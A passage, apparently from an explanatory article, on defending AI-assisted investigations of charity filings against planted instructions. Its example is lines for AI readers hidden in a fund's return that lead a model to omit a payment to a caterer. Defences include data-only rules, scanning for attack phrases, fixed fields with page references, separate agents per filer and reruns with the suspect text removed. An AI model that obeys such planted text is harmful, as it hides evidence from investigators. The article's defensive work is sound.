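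| Real quotations credited to the wrong document, smaller sets | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Real quotations credited to the wrong document, larger sets | 0.6% | 9.2% |

No invented quotations were found among 3,643, which is strong evidence that they are rare, probably fewer than one in 1,200. The wrong attributions deserve more attention, since rates of 0.5 to 0.6 percent imply about 20 of them. One such error could attribute the caterer's description of itself to the company register, making the caterer's own claim look like independent evidence.

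These figures don't measure resistance to planted instructions, because a model that obeyed a planted line and left out the caterer could still quote everything else perfectly. INDRA defends against them with standing instructions that the model treat everything in a document as data, and with a script that looks for familiar attack phrases. The article gives no success rate for these defences and refers readers to an online appendix on hostile documents.

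A quotation check can also approve planted text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a compliance report with a hidden false claim about a security certificate. Two common extraction programs output the claim as ordinary text, so a script that checked quotations against their output would approve it. INDRA is less exposed to hidden text because it works from OCR text. But it would still approve the false "no" on Marrow Bay's return, just as it approved Exxon's words about the climate.

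### Fixed fields with page references

When a model writes a free-form summary, it can easily leave something out without anyone noticing. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) recommends that court AI tools use fixed formats instead. A summarising tool would have fields for the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties. Each entry should preferably cite the document, page or passage that supports it. Software can then check for empty fields and missing references. It can also block or flag wording that belongs in a ruling, such as "I grant the request", if a tool that should only summarise produces it.

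An investigator could require the model to fill in similar fields for every charity, including its five largest suppliers and the amount it paid each one, with a page reference or the words "not found". She might not notice that Marrow Bay's suppliers were missing from an ordinary summary, but a form would show the gap, and she could open the return to see why. A model that filled the gap with a different supplier would have to cite a page that didn't support the entry.

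CNJ warns that checks on a tool's output catch leaked secrets better than subtle distortion, because a summary can look impartial and still reflect a planted instruction. Fixed fields also cover only the questions that someone thought to include. The false "no" would still fit its field and cite the right page. Naming the field "business with relatives, as reported by the charity" would at least make readers less likely to mistake the fund's answer for a finding.

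### A separate agent for each filer

INDRA can divide a large search among six or more agents that each read up to 500,000 tokens. The agents then compare their results and write a joint report. Every agent starts with no memory of earlier sessions, so a misleading note from one investigation can't affect the next.

INDRA groups documents by relevance, but an investigator could group them by filer. One agent would read Marrow Bay's filings, another the caterer's, and a third the former employee's lawsuit. Each would fill in the same form, and a final agent would compare the forms without seeing the documents. An instruction planted in the fund's return could distort the first agent's form, but it couldn't change how the other agents read the caterer's filings or the lawsuit.

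The forms need to be narrow. If they had room for long notes, the first agent could copy the planted instruction into them and pass it to the final agent. Names, amounts, dates and page numbers leave much less space for an instruction. However, an agent reading only the fund's return may not realise that a name on page 12 matters, so the final agent must be able to send back short questions about names it has found elsewhere. INDRA's published figures don't include a test of this arrangement, and running several agents costs more than running one.

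### Rerunning a finding without the suspect text

Suppose an agent reports that Marrow Bay's spending is ordinary, and the investigator then notices the lines for AI readers on Schedule O. She should first open the original return to the pages the agent cited and check whether they support the finding. Then she can delete the lines from a copy of the return, put that copy in the document set and repeat the question.

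She can't learn much from a single rerun, because a model rarely answers a complex question the same way twice. Akselrad and Proctor call this the Heraclitus effect. She needs to run both versions several times with the same model and settings. Each run should be a new session, since earlier questions in a conversation influence later answers. CNJ recommends that courts log the model version, instructions and settings when they suspect manipulation, which lets them repeat a run under controlled conditions.

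Suppose the payment to the caterer appears in two of ten answers with the planted lines and in nine of ten without them. If the lines had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance only five or six times in 1,000 comparisons. She could conclude almost nothing from a result of eight with the lines and nine without.

She should delete only the suspect lines, because the return also reports the payment. If she removed the whole return, the caterer might disappear from the answers simply because the payment record was missing.

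Removing all of one filer's documents can show how much a conclusion depends on that filer, even if nobody suspects a particular document. With five filers, the investigator could run the question ten times on the full set and ten times with each filer's documents removed in turn, or 60 runs in total. At Trident's highest cost per task, those runs would cost about $14, though a long investigation would cost more.

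Suppose the agent first reported that the fund did no business with its director's relatives. When the investigator removes the fund's own filings and asks again, the agent replies that it has no information on the subject. The finding might still be true, but she now knows that it rested entirely on the fund's own statements, and she can look up who owns the catering firm before she publishes the finding.
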